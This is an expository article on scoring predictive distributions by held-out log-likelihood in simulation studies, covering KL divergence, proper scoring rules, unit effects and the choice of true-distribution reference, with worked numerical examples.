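# Scoring predictive distributions by held-out log-likelihood in simulations where the true distribution is known

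## Predictive distributions, simulators and held-out data

A predictive distribution assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every possible outcome. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers commonly score predictive distributions by held-out log-likelihood, which is the average log probability (or log density) they assign to observations that were not used to build them. In a simulation study, the researcher writes the process that generates the data, and so knows the true distribution of each outcome and can score it in the same way. The true distribution's score minus the predictive distribution's score estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

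### Forecasting a whole distribution

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a high of 21 degrees tomorrow. A predictive distribution covers every possible high, and a user can calculate from it the mean, a 90% interval or the chance of passing 25 degrees. Most predictive distributions depend on inputs x, such as the season, today's pressure and the readings at a nearby station. The conditional distribution of the outcome y given x is the distribution of y among cases that share the same x, and p(y | x) usually denotes its probability or density.

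The best point forecast can be a value that the outcome almost never takes. In *Agentic Distributional Regression*, Tedesco and Finazzi (2026) present a method in which a language-model agent writes the forecasting formula as a short program. They test it on a simulated process with x between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.5, the outcome follows a single normal distribution. From 0.5 upwards, it comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions whose centres move apart as x increases. At x = 0.8, the centres are 0 and 1.68, and each branch has a standard deviation of 0.15. The best point forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, 0.84, which is more than five standard deviations from either centre. A predictive distribution with two peaks can represent both branches.

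When the outcomes are categories, the forecast is a set of probabilities that sum to one. When y is continuous, any exact value has probability zero, so the forecast is a density instead. The probability that y falls in a small interval around a point is approximately the density at that point times the interval's width. The standard normal distribution has a density of about 0.399 at its centre, so an interval 0.01 wide there has a probability of about 0.004. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 3.99 at its centre, and an interval of the same width there has a probability of about 0.04.

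### Training data and held-out data

The data-generating process (DGP) is the rule that generates the data. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, use the term for the true density of each observation given everything relevant to it. In a simulation, the DGP is also code. The researcher chooses how to draw x and then how to draw y given x, and the program can produce any number of pairs.

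The researcher gives the forecasting method a sample from this rule, the training set, but not the rule itself. Held-out data are further observations from the same process that were not used in fitting or tuning. They matter because a flexible method can score very well on its training set and still predict new observations poorly. A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump of probability on each training point and averages the bumps. Narrowing the bumps raises the density at the training points without limit, but new observations then fall into the gaps between them. In *Adaptive Kernel Density Estimation with Pre-training*, Zhang and Deng (2026) use a neural network to choose the shape of each bump and tune the overall bump width on the sample itself. They score each point using only the bumps on the other points, because otherwise the width could shrink towards zero.

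Many studies also keep a third sample, a validation set, for choosing settings such as a network's size. A test set used to choose the model is no longer held out, even if it was never used for fitting. *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026), which compares methods on simulated data, uses 5,000 pairs for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 unseen pairs for the final evaluation in each run.

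### The negative log-likelihood

For one outcome y, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a forecast with density or probability p is

NLL = −ln p(y | x).

Lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over a test set of n pairs the score is the plain average,

average NLL = −(1/n) × [ln p(y₁ | x₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | xₙ)].

This quantity has several names in the literature, and its sign varies. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) use the test log-likelihood, where higher is better, and note that others report its negative as the negative log predictive density (NLPD). Forecasters tend to say "logarithmic score" or "log score". Readers of a results table therefore need to check whether higher or lower values are better.

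As an example of the arithmetic, suppose a simulator draws each day's weather as dry, light rain or heavy rain, with the true probabilities below.

| Outcome | Forecast probability | NLL of forecast | True probability | NLL of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Light rain | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Heavy rain | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The test set has three days, with dry weather on the first and last and light rain on the second. The forecast scores (0.511 + 1.204 + 0.511) / 3 = 0.742 nats, and the true distribution scores (0.693 + 1.204 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.863. The forecast is wrong but scores 0.12 nats better than the true distribution, because it put too little probability on heavy rain and no heavy rain fell. If the last day had heavy rain instead, the forecast's average would rise to 1.339 and the true distribution's to 1.169. The true distribution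 has the lowest expected score, averaged over all the days the simulator might produce, but a wrong forecast may well score better on a handful of days.

For a continuous outcome and a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

NLL = ln s + ½ ln(2π) + (y − m)² / (2s²).

The ln s term penalises wide forecasts. The last term penalises misses, and penalises them more when the forecast is narrow. The NLL can be negative because densities can exceed one. For example, an outcome at the exact centre of a forecast with s = 0.1 scores about −1.38. A single NLL value means little by itself because it depends on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100, which adds ln 100, about 4.6 nats, to every forecast's score. The difference between two forecasts' scores on the same outcomes does not change, which is one reason to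 care about differences.

### Where the score came from

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and he mentioned a connection with information theory. Two years earlier, Glenn Brier had proposed a squared-error score for yes-or-no events. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A score is now called proper if forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than their honest beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of proper scores to Good's paper and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. They also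 list later names for the log score, including "ignorance score" and "predictive deviance".

Economists began evaluating whole densities rather late. In 1997 Diebold and colleagues found that almost all work on judging forecasts concerned point forecasts. They thought this was because building a density had required dubious assumptions, users had been content with point and interval forecasts, and evaluating densities looked hard. They proposed checks on whether a density forecast was correct, but no score for ranking several incorrect ones. Economists adopted the log score for that purpose in the following decade. Amisano and Giacomini, in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, used it in a test that compares the out-of-sample accuracy of two density forecasts. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, used the negative predictive log-likelihood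 to compare 80 models of daily stock-index returns, which combined ten distributions with eight models of changing volatility. Models that allowed for skewness and for long memory in the variance clearly beat the benchmark, which had normally distributed shocks.

Researchers use the log score both to fit conditional density models and to evaluate them on new data. Mixture density networks, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, are neural networks that output the weights, means and scales of a mixture of normal distributions for each x. Researchers train them by maximum likelihood, which, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, amounts to minimising the average log score on the training data. Tedesco and Finazzi likewise judge their agent's programs by the average NLL on new observations, although their simulation tables instead report the distance between true and fitted quantiles.

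### What a simulation adds

With real data, the true distribution is unknown. Researchers can still rank two forecasts because, as Bao and colleagues note, the unknown true density cancels when one expected score is subtracted from the other. But the ranking doesn't show how close the better forecast is to the truth. Deshpande and colleagues, deriving the link between log-likelihood and KL divergence, call the case of a known true distribution "unrealistic", which is right for real data. In a simulation the true distribution is known, so researchers can score the true density on the same test points as the forecasts, as Zhang and Deng do under the name "Oracle reference", and measure the remaining gap. Simulation also makes it easier to get test data. Each real observation kept for testing is lost to fitting, whereas a simulator can produce new test outcomes with some extra computing time,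 and a larger test set reduces the noise in the average score.

A study of this kind runs in the following order.

1. Write the data-generating process, including a way to evaluate its density. This second part can fail: the 2026 comparison of conditional estimators has exact formulas for seven of its synthetic processes and has to approximate the density for two others.
2. Draw a training set, and a validation set if the methods have settings to tune.
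3. Fit each forecasting method on those data alone.
4. Draw a fresh test set from the same process. Zhang and Deng use 3,000 points.
5. Compute the NLL of every forecast, and of the true distribution, on the same test outcomes.
6. Subtract the true distribution's NLL from each forecast's and average over the test set. The result is the forecast's excess NLL.
7. Go back to step 2 and repeat with new data. Each full pass is a replication.

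The last step reduces the influence of a lucky training sample, and the number of runs varies widely between studies. Tedesco and Finazzi use 100 replicates at each of two training-set sizes. Zhang and Deng draw ten target distributions per setting and five fitting samples from each, for 50 runs. The 2026 comparison uses only ten runs because its methods require so much computation.

### The running example

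The smallest useful case involves no learning at all. Let N(m, s²) stand for the normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and let the truth be that Y given x follows N(x, 1). Three fixed forecasts take the place of fitted models:

- Forecast A is N(x + 0.2, 1). Its spread is right and its centre is 0.2 too high at every x.
- Forecast B is N(x, 1.2²). Its centre is right and its standard deviation is 20% too large.
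- Forecast C is N(x, 0.8²). Its centre is also right, but its standard deviation is 20% too small.

How the simulator draws x makes no difference here, because all three forecasts shift with x exactly as the truth does. Each score therefore depends only on y − x, which follows N(0, 1) whatever x is. Since every distribution is normal, anyone running the simulation can calculate the exact expected scores by hand and check the output against them.

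## Why the true distribution has the lowest expected score

In the weather example, a wrong forecast scored 0.12 nats better than the true distribution over three simulated days. Its average score over all the days the simulator could produce is worse than the true distribution's, and a little algebra gives the exact difference.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let p be the true distribution of an outcome Y, and let q be a forecast. If the outcome is y, the forecast's NLL is −ln q(y). Adding and subtracting ln p(y) splits it into two parts:

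−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln [p(y) / q(y)].

The expected NLL is the average of this over outcomes drawn from the truth, so each y gets the weight p(y):

expected NLL of q = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

The quantity −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of the truth, H(p). It doesn't involve the forecast at all. The quantity Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)] is the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast, KL(p ‖ q). For a continuous outcome, integrals replace the sums. In short,

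expected NLL of q = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

In the weather example, the true probabilities of dry weather, light rain and heavy rain are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The entropy is 1.030 nats and the forecast's expected NLL is 1.077, which is 0.047 higher. Heavy rain adds 0.139 to this difference because the forecast gave it too little probability, and dry weather subtracts 0.091 because the forecast gave it too much.

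The order of p and q matters. Here KL(p ‖ q) is 0.047 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.040. A simulation study estimates KL(p ‖ q) because the test outcomes are drawn from the true distribution, p. The derivation also assumes that q is fixed before those outcomes are drawn. If q has been tuned on the test set, the formula no longer describes its average score there, which is the formal reason for holding data out.

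### Why the divergence is never negative

The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards. The average of the logs of some numbers is therefore never more than the log of their average. The logs of 1 and 4 average 0.693, for instance, while the log of 2.5 is 0.916. This is Jensen's inequality. Applied to the ratio q(Y)/p(Y), with Y drawn from the truth, it gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = E[ln (q(Y)/p(Y))] ≤ ln E[q(Y)/p(Y)] = ln Σ q(y) ≤ ln 1 = 0.

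The middle equality holds because multiplying q(y)/p(y) by p(y) gives q(y). The sum runs only over outcomes that are possible under the true distribution, so the forecast's probabilities for them add up to at most one. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and no forecast can have a lower expected NLL than the true distribution.

When is it exactly zero? The logarithm bends everywhere, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only if q(y)/p(y) is the same number for every possible outcome. The last step is an equality only if the forecast puts no probability on impossible outcomes. Together these force the ratio to be one, and the forecast is the truth. (For densities, the two may still differ on a set of points with total probability zero.)

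A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the truth, and strictly proper if no other forecast even ties with it. A researcher can take a gap of zero to mean a perfect forecast only if the score is strictly proper. The squared error of the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper. In the running example, forecasts B and C have the right centre but the wrong spread, yet both have an expected squared error of 1, the same as the truth's.

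Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the average of the densities themselves instead of their logs. Gneiting and Raftery show that when the truth is a standard normal distribution, a uniform forecast on a narrow interval around zero gets a better average than the true distribution. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the uniform forecast has an average density of 0.383, against 0.282 for the truth, although it gives zero density to outcomes that occur more than 60% of the time.

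Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) state in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the log score is strictly proper among densities with finite entropy. Without finite entropy, the subtraction is undefined. The condition is mild, since even the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, has an entropy of about 2.53 nats.

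For a yes-or-no event with true probability p, the entropy plotted against p is an arch, zero at both ends and 0.693 in the middle. A forecaster who always quotes 10% has an expected NLL of −p ln 0.1 − (1 − p) ln 0.9, which is a straight line in p. The line touches the arch at p = 0.1 and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.2, for example, the line is at 0.545 and the arch at 0.500. The vertical distance between them is the KL divergence. Gneiting and Raftery's general theory shows that any other strictly concave curve, with its tangents, produces another strictly proper score. (They write scores as rewards, so their curves are convex.) Each proper score therefore has its own measure of how far a forecast's expected score is from that of the true distribution, which they call its divergence function.

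### Averaging over inputs

Most forecasts depend on inputs x. The decomposition holds separately at each x, and averaging over the inputs that the simulator draws gives

expected NLL of q = average over x of H(p(· | x)) + average over x of KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)).

The average entropy is the entropy floor. Waghmare and Ziegel give a matching theorem for scoring rules in general. A score is strictly proper exactly when its average over inputs and outcomes is lowest for forecasts that equal the true conditional distribution at almost every x, and only for those.

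The simulator's choice of inputs therefore sets the weights. A forecast that matches the true distribution for nine inputs in ten and has an excess of 0.2 nats on the rest has the same average excess, 0.02 nats, as a forecast with an excess of 0.02 nats on every input. Errors at inputs that the simulator never draws do not affect the expected score, however large they are.

A misspecified model never reaches the floor, however much data it has. In the two-branch process that Tedesco and Finazzi simulate, the two-peaked truth at x = 0.8 has an entropy of 0.215 nats. The best single normal forecast matches the truth's mean and variance, so it is centred at 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.853. Its expected NLL is 1.260 nats, and the 1.05-nat difference comes entirely from the forecast's normal shape. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, also uses the average entropy of the truth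 as the floor, and calls the distance from it to the score of the best forecast that a given neural-network model can express the "representation gap".

### Forecasts A, B and C

The truth in the running example is N(x, 1). For a normal forecast whose centre is off by m and whose standard deviation is s, the expected squared miss is 1 + m², so

expected NLL = ln s + ½ ln(2π) + (1 + m²) / (2s²).

The constant ½ ln(2π) is 0.919. The excess column below comes from unrounded values.

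| Forecast | ln s | (1 + m²) / (2s²) | Expected NLL | Excess NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, N(x, 1) | 0 | 0.500 | 1.419 | 0 |
| A, N(x + 0.2, 1) | 0 | 0.520 | 1.439 | 0.020 |
| B, N(x, 1.2²) | 0.182 | 0.347 | 1.448 | 0.030 |
| C, N(x, 0.8²) | −0.223 | 0.781 | 1.477 | 0.058 |

B's standard deviation is 20% too large and C's is 20% too small, yet C's excess is almost twice B's. This is partly because 0.8 is further from 1 than 1.2 is in terms of ratios. But the narrower forecast still has the larger excess when one forecast multiplies the true standard deviation by a factor and the other divides it by the same factor.

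| Factor | Excess if too wide | Excess if too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 6.114 |

The penalty for a forecast that is too wide comes from ln s, which grows slowly, while the penalty for one that is too narrow comes from 1/(2s²), which grows very fast as s shrinks because ordinary outcomes then lie many forecast standard deviations from the centre. For small errors the two penalties are nearly equal. Both are close to the square of the proportional error, so a spread that is 1% too wide or too narrow raises the expected score by about 0.0001 nats.

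This asymmetry depends on the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the log score penalizes the too-narrow forecast more when the truth and the forecast share a normal, exponential, Laplace or gamma shape and differ only in scale. For the Cauchy distribution the two penalties are equal, and for the inverse gamma, a right-skewed distribution on positive numbers, the too-wide forecast is penalized more. Because the normal case is common, a researcher who uses the log score to choose between two wrong models will often end up with the wider one, a tendency Buchweitz and colleagues warn about.

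### What subtracting the truth adds

Subtracting the true distribution's score from the scores of two forecasts, A and B, never changes which ranks higher, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. The entropy of the true distribution p cancels when we compare the forecasts, so the expected difference between the NLLs of B and A is KL(p ‖ B) − KL(p ‖ A).

Subtracting the floor gives the scores a zero point and a scale for judging differences. The scores of A and B, 1.439 and 1.448, show that A is better by about 0.01 nats, but not whether that is most of the remaining room for improvement or a tiny part of it. Since the floor is 1.419, replacing B with A removes about a third of B's excess. Subtracting the floor also makes scores from different simulators comparable. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the floor would be −0.884, and a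 mediocre forecast there would have a far lower NLL than a perfect forecast of the original process. Gneiting and Raftery note more generally that comparing scores from different sets of situations mixes up how predictable the outcomes were with how good the forecasts were.

### Units and transformations

If Y in the running example is a length, changing its units from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats to every NLL, including that of the true distribution.

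| Unit | Truth | A | C | C minus A | A's reduction as a share of C's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | −5.489 | −5.469 | −5.431 | 0.038 | −0.7% |
| Metres | 1.419 | 1.439 | 1.477 | 0.038 | 2.6% |
| Centimetres | 6.024 | 6.044 | 6.082 | 0.038 | 0.6% |

The forecasts are identical in all three rows. The difference stays at 0.038 nats, but the percentage goes from −0.7 to 2.6. In units of about 4.38 metres, C's expected NLL would be zero and the percentage would be undefined. A claim that a method "improves the NLL by 5%" on a continuous outcome therefore depends on the choice of unit as much as on the method.

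A percentage of a difference is more defensible. If x follows a standard normal distribution, a baseline forecast that ignores x is N(0, 2), and its excess is 0.347 nats. A closes 94% of the distance from that baseline to the floor, B 91% and C 83%, and these percentages are the same in any unit. Gneiting and Raftery caution that such ratios, called skill scores, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They are fine for describing a result, but excess NLL is the safer basis for choosing the best forecast.

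*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) proves that differences in log score stay the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation of the outcome, not just a change of units. One example is cubing wind speed to get a quantity proportional to wind power. The transformation multiplies every forecast's density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels in the difference.

The factor is easy to forget. Researchers who simulate incomes often fit a model to log income. To convert that model's NLL to the income scale, they must add ln y for each outcome y, about 10.8 nats at an income of 50,000. If they subtract a true score calculated on the income scale from a model score calculated on the log scale, the result isn't a divergence and may well be very negative.

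### Reading nats as likelihood ratios

A small excess, such as 0.02 nats per outcome, accumulates because the log-likelihoods of independent outcomes add. Over n outcomes, the true distribution's log-likelihood exceeds the forecast's by 0.02n nats on average, so a typical likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution is exp(0.02n).

| Forecast | Ratio per outcome | Ratio after 100 outcomes | Outcomes needed for a ratio of 10 |
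|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 7.4 | about 115 |
| B | 1.03 | 19 | about 78 |
| C | 1.06 | 334 | about 40 |

So the true distribution typically gives an outcome 2% more density than A does, and over a thousand outcomes the ratio compounds to around 500 million to one. These are geometric averages, because they come from averaging logs. Du interprets score differences the same way in bits, where an advantage of one bit (0.693 nats) means that one forecast gave the actual outcome, on average, twice the probability that the other did.

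Du also describes an older interpretation in terms of gambling. If a bookmaker sets fair odds from the wrong weather forecast, a gambler who knows the true probabilities can profit by spreading all their money over the three outcomes each day in proportion to those probabilities. Their wealth is multiplied by 0.83 on a dry day, 1 on a day of light rain and 2 on a day of heavy rain. The log of their wealth grows by an average of 0.047 a day, which is exactly the KL divergence, so their money doubles about every 15 days. Whether 0.047 nats is a big error depends on how many times someone will rely on the forecast.

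### Locality

The NLL depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call such a score local. The density the forecast assigns elsewhere affects the score only when other outcomes occur.

The log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved this while studying how scientists should design experiments when they cannot say what their results will be worth. The theorem requires the score to be strictly proper, local and sufficiently smooth. Any such score, written as a loss, has the form

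−a ln q(y) + f(y),

where a is a positive constant and f doesn't depend on the forecast. Neither freedom matters much here. The constant a only changes the unit, for instance from nats to bits, and f(y) cancels when one forecast's score is subtracted from another's.

Suppose the outcome falls into one of several categories and the loss is s(q(y)) for some smooth function s. The forecast q that minimises the expected loss Σ p(y) s(q(y)), with probabilities adding to one, must make p(y) s′(q(y)) the same for every category, since otherwise moving a little probability from one category to another would lower the expected loss. Propriety requires the minimum to be at q = p, so t s′(t) must take the same value at every probability t in the true distribution. This must hold for every possible true distribution, which forces t s′(t) to be constant when there are three or more categories. The only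 functions s that satisfy this are multiples of ln t plus a constant.

The argument fails with two categories because the condition then links only t and 1 − t, and the squared error (1 − t)² also satisfies it. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the categorical result for more than two categories in 1966, as Bickel (2007) recounts in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. McCutcheon (2019) showed in *In favor of logarithmic scoring* that the result doesn't need the smoothness assumption.

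The word "essentially" is also needed because many more proper scores count as local under a looser definition. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, allow a score to depend on the derivatives of the density at the outcome as well as its value. Researchers can compute the additional scores even for a density known only up to a constant factor.

Bernardo argued that a score should be local, meaning that it should judge a scientist's final conclusions only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. Du adds that non-local scores can reward the wrong thing. For example, the continuous ranked probability score, common in weather forecasting, gives a forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the forecast's median. For the two-branch distribution above, the median is 0.84, a value to which the forecast gave practically no probability.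 Local scores also take little computation. Scoring a language model requires only the probability of the text that occurred, not a sum over all possible texts.

The argument against local scores is that they give no credit for a near miss. Suppose the wind speed is 10 metres per second. One forecast put all its probability between 10.1 and 11, and another put all of it between 30 and 31. Both gave the outcome zero density, so both receive an infinite NLL, though the first would have been far more useful to a wind farm operator. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's position debatable for this reason, and note that atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores that are sensitive to distance.

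Du objects that non-local scores are hard to interpret without the true distribution, which forecasters almost never have. This objection is weaker in a simulation, where the true distribution is known and the excess under the continuous ranked probability score is the squared difference between the true and forecast cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all values. The log score still has the advantages that its excess doesn't depend on the scale of the outcome and translates directly into likelihood ratios. These are good reasons to use it to measure how far a forecast is from the truth, but weaker ones when the forecast feeds a decision in which small errors do much less harm than large ones.

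## Which true distribution to use as the reference

Many simulators have more than one true distribution, although the previous section wrote the truth as a single p(y | x). A simulator may draw its parameters at the start of each replication, and may also generate hidden variables that the forecaster never sees. The researcher knows all of these quantities and the forecaster knows only some, so the excess NLL of a forecast depends on which of them the reference conditions on.

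In the running example, the baseline forecast N(0, 2), which ignores x, has an excess of 0.347 nats. That is a poor forecast if the forecaster could have used x. But if nobody outside the simulator can observe x, N(0, 2) is the best possible forecast, and no method can reduce that excess.

### Three candidates

Let θ be the simulator's parameters, z its hidden variables, x the inputs the forecaster observes, and D the training data. The researcher can choose among three references.

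- The simulator reference, p(y | x, z, θ), is the distribution from which the program actually draws the outcome.
- The observable reference, p(y | x, θ), still uses the true parameters but averages over the hidden variables, given what the forecaster can observe.
- The Bayesian reference, p(y | x, D), uses neither z nor θ. It takes the prior distribution from which the simulator drew θ, updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution, and averages the observable reference over that posterior.

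Without hidden variables, the simulator and observable references are the same. With them, the simulator reference has the lower expected NLL. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that under any strictly proper score, the ideal forecast based on more information has the better expected score, unless the extra information is irrelevant to the outcome once the forecaster has the rest. This result is for scores of whole distributions. In one of their examples, a hidden coin flip changes the spread of the outcome but not one of its quantiles, so seeing the coin would not improve a score for that quantile alone.

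The Bayesian reference has a higher expected NLL than the observable one because a finite training set leaves some uncertainty about θ. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, call the difference the minimum excess risk. It is the lowest expected loss achievable by learning from the data, minus the lowest achievable when the parameters are known. It never increases as the training set grows.

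### Splitting the excess

Suppose a method turns the training data into a forecast q(y | x, D). For any single outcome y, the log ratio between the simulator reference and the forecast breaks into three pieces:

ln [p(y | x, z, θ) / q(y | x, D)] = ln [p(y | x, z, θ) / p(y | x, θ)] + ln [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D)] + ln [p(y | x, D) / q(y | x, D)].

Each denominator on the right cancels the next numerator. The left side is the forecast's excess NLL over the simulator reference, and averaging over everything the simulator draws gives

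excess NLL = missing information + estimation error + the method's own error.

Missing information is the average KL divergence from the simulator reference to the observable one. It measures how much the hidden variables would have helped a forecaster who already knew the parameters θ. Estimation error is the average KL divergence from the observable reference to the Bayesian one. Xu and Raginsky call this the minimum excess risk and show that, under the log score, it equals the mutual information between θ and the new outcome, given x and the training data. This is how much learning θ would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

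The method's own error is the average of KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D)). The simulator never draws outcomes from p(y | x, D), but the pooled outcomes of all replications that produce the same D and x follow this Bayesian reference exactly, because those replications come from different values of θ in the proportions that the posterior gives. No forecast built from x and D can have a lower average NLL over those replications than this reference. The estimation error is therefore unavoidable, while better modelling or more careful fitting could remove the method's own error.

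For a smooth model with d parameters and n training observations, Xu and Raginsky find that the estimation error is at most about d/(2n) for large n. With 40 unknown parameters and 1,000 training pairs, even the best possible method can therefore have a log loss about 0.02 nats above that of the true distribution, which is as large as forecast A's entire excess in the running example.

### When the split is exact

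The cancellation is algebra and holds for every outcome. Reading each average as a KL divergence takes more.

The simulator must draw a new θ in each replication, from the same prior that the Bayesian reference uses. Given θ and x, the test outcome must also be independent of the training data. Independent observations satisfy this condition, but in a time series past values may affect the current one directly, in which case x must include the relevant past values. The method may use x, D and its own random numbers, but nothing else that depends on θ, z or the test outcomes. Finally, the averages must be finite.

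Many studies violate the condition on θ by using the same fixed parameters in every replication. The three pieces still add up to the excess, and missing information and estimation error are still divergences, but the last piece is not and can be negative. A method that happens to favour the chosen parameters can then beat the Bayesian reference, sometimes by a lot.

### An unknown mean

Suppose the forecaster sees n observations from N(μ, 1), knows the variance but not μ, and must forecast the next observation. There are no hidden variables yet, so the reference is N(μ, 1).

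Plugging the sample mean ȳ into the formula gives the obvious forecast, N(ȳ, 1). A normal forecast with the correct variance of 1 and a mean that is off by m has an excess of m²/2. The sample mean has a mean squared error of 1/n, so the expected excess is 1/(2n).

This forecast is too narrow. The next observation misses ȳ both because of its own noise, with variance 1, and because ȳ is not μ, which adds 1/n. For a forecast N(ȳ, s²), the expected NLL is therefore

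ln s + ½ ln(2π) + (1 + 1/n) / (2s²),

which is lowest when s² = 1 + 1/n. Putting that value in and subtracting the truth's 1.419 leaves an expected excess of ½ ln(1 + 1/n). The resulting forecast, N(ȳ, 1 + 1/n), is also the Bayesian predictive distribution under a flat prior, which gives every value of μ equal weight.

The plug-in forecast has an expected excess of 0.500 nats at n = 1 and 0.0500 at n = 10, compared with 0.347 and 0.0477 for the flat-prior forecast. At n = 100 the two differ by only about 0.00002 nats. The flat-prior forecast always has the smaller excess, but that excess never reaches zero because a finite sample doesn't determine μ exactly.

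John Aitchison proved in *Goodness of Prediction Fit* (1975) that the Bayesian predictive distribution minimises the average KL divergence under whatever prior generated the parameter. He also proved that the flat-prior forecast beats the plug-in forecast at every value of μ. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) recounts both results. Kuboki's general explanation is that plugging in an estimate amounts to assuming it is the true value, which can seriously understate how widely new outcomes will vary.

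A simulator cannot draw μ from a flat prior, because equal weights over the whole number line do not form a probability distribution. If the simulator instead draws μ from N(0, 1) in each replication, the Bayesian reference pulls the sample mean slightly towards zero, and its expected excess is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), or 0.0435 at n = 10.

To include information the forecaster lacks, let each outcome be μ + z + noise, where z is hidden and has variance 0.36, and the noise has variance 0.64. When z is unknown, each outcome still follows N(μ, 1), but the simulator reference is now N(μ + z, 0.64). Its expected NLL is 0.2231 nats (−ln 0.8) lower than that of N(μ, 1). The table gives the split at n = 10, calculated from unrounded values.

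| Forecast | Missing information | Estimation error | Method's own error | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 0.2231 | 0.0435 | 0 | 0.2666 |
| Flat prior, N(ȳ, 1 + 1/n) | 0.2231 | 0.0435 | 0.0041 | 0.2708 |
| Plug-in, N(ȳ, 1) | 0.2231 | 0.0435 | 0.0065 | 0.2731 |

Against the simulator reference, the three forecasts look almost equally bad, and a better method could remove only about 2% of the plug-in forecast's excess. Researchers should use the observable reference, which leaves out the 0.2231, to measure how far a forecast is from the best that anyone could do with the same inputs and unlimited data. They should use the Bayesian reference to decide whether a better method is worth looking for, and the simulator reference to judge how much measuring z would help.

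The Bayesian reference also helps check the code. If the simulator draws μ from N(0, 1) for each replication, no method can have an expected log loss less than 0.0435 nats above that of N(μ, 1) at n = 10. If a method's average loss stays below that bound over many replications, the method has probably had access to the test data, or the simulator and the reference use different priors.

The check fails if the study fixes μ. At μ = 3, the N(0, 1) prior pulls the forecast too far toward zero, and the Bayesian reference has an expected excess of 0.0738, which is higher than that of both the flat-prior and plug-in forecasts. The flat-prior forecast has a lower expected excess than the Bayesian reference whenever μ is more than about 1.45 from zero, which happens in roughly 15% of draws from the prior. Averaged over all draws from the prior, the Bayesian reference still has the lowest excess.

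A researcher with a fixed μ can reasonably use the flat-prior forecast as the reference instead when there is one unknown mean. George and colleagues show that its expected excess is the same for every μ and that no forecast has a smaller worst-case expected excess. It is a weaker choice when the outcome is a vector of three or more independent components, each with its own unknown mean. Brown, George and Xu (2008) prove in *Admissible predictive density estimation* that other forecasts then do at least as well at every μ and better at some, including one whose prior puts more weight near a chosen point. No such forecast exists with one or two components. A method that beats the flat-prior forecast in a ten-dimensional simulation may therefore be sound.

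### Hidden volatility

Financial returns are a common case of a hidden variable, because their spread changes from day to day and nobody observes it directly. *Estimation of time series by Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2026) simulates returns from a standard model of this kind, called a stochastic volatility model:

xₜ = 0.2 exp(hₜ / 2) vₜ, with hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 ηₜ.

Here xₜ is the return at time t, hₜ is the hidden log-volatility, and vₜ and ηₜ are independent random shocks with variance 1. If we assume the shocks are normal, the simulator reference is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 exp(hₜ / 2). In the long run hₜ has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the standard deviation of the reference mostly stays between 0.16 and 0.25.

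A forecaster who knows all three parameters and every past return still does not know hₜ. A run of large past returns suggests high volatility, but each return is a very noisy measurement of volatility. Not knowing hₜ causes a loss in the log score but not in a score for median forecasts, because the median return is zero whatever hₜ is.

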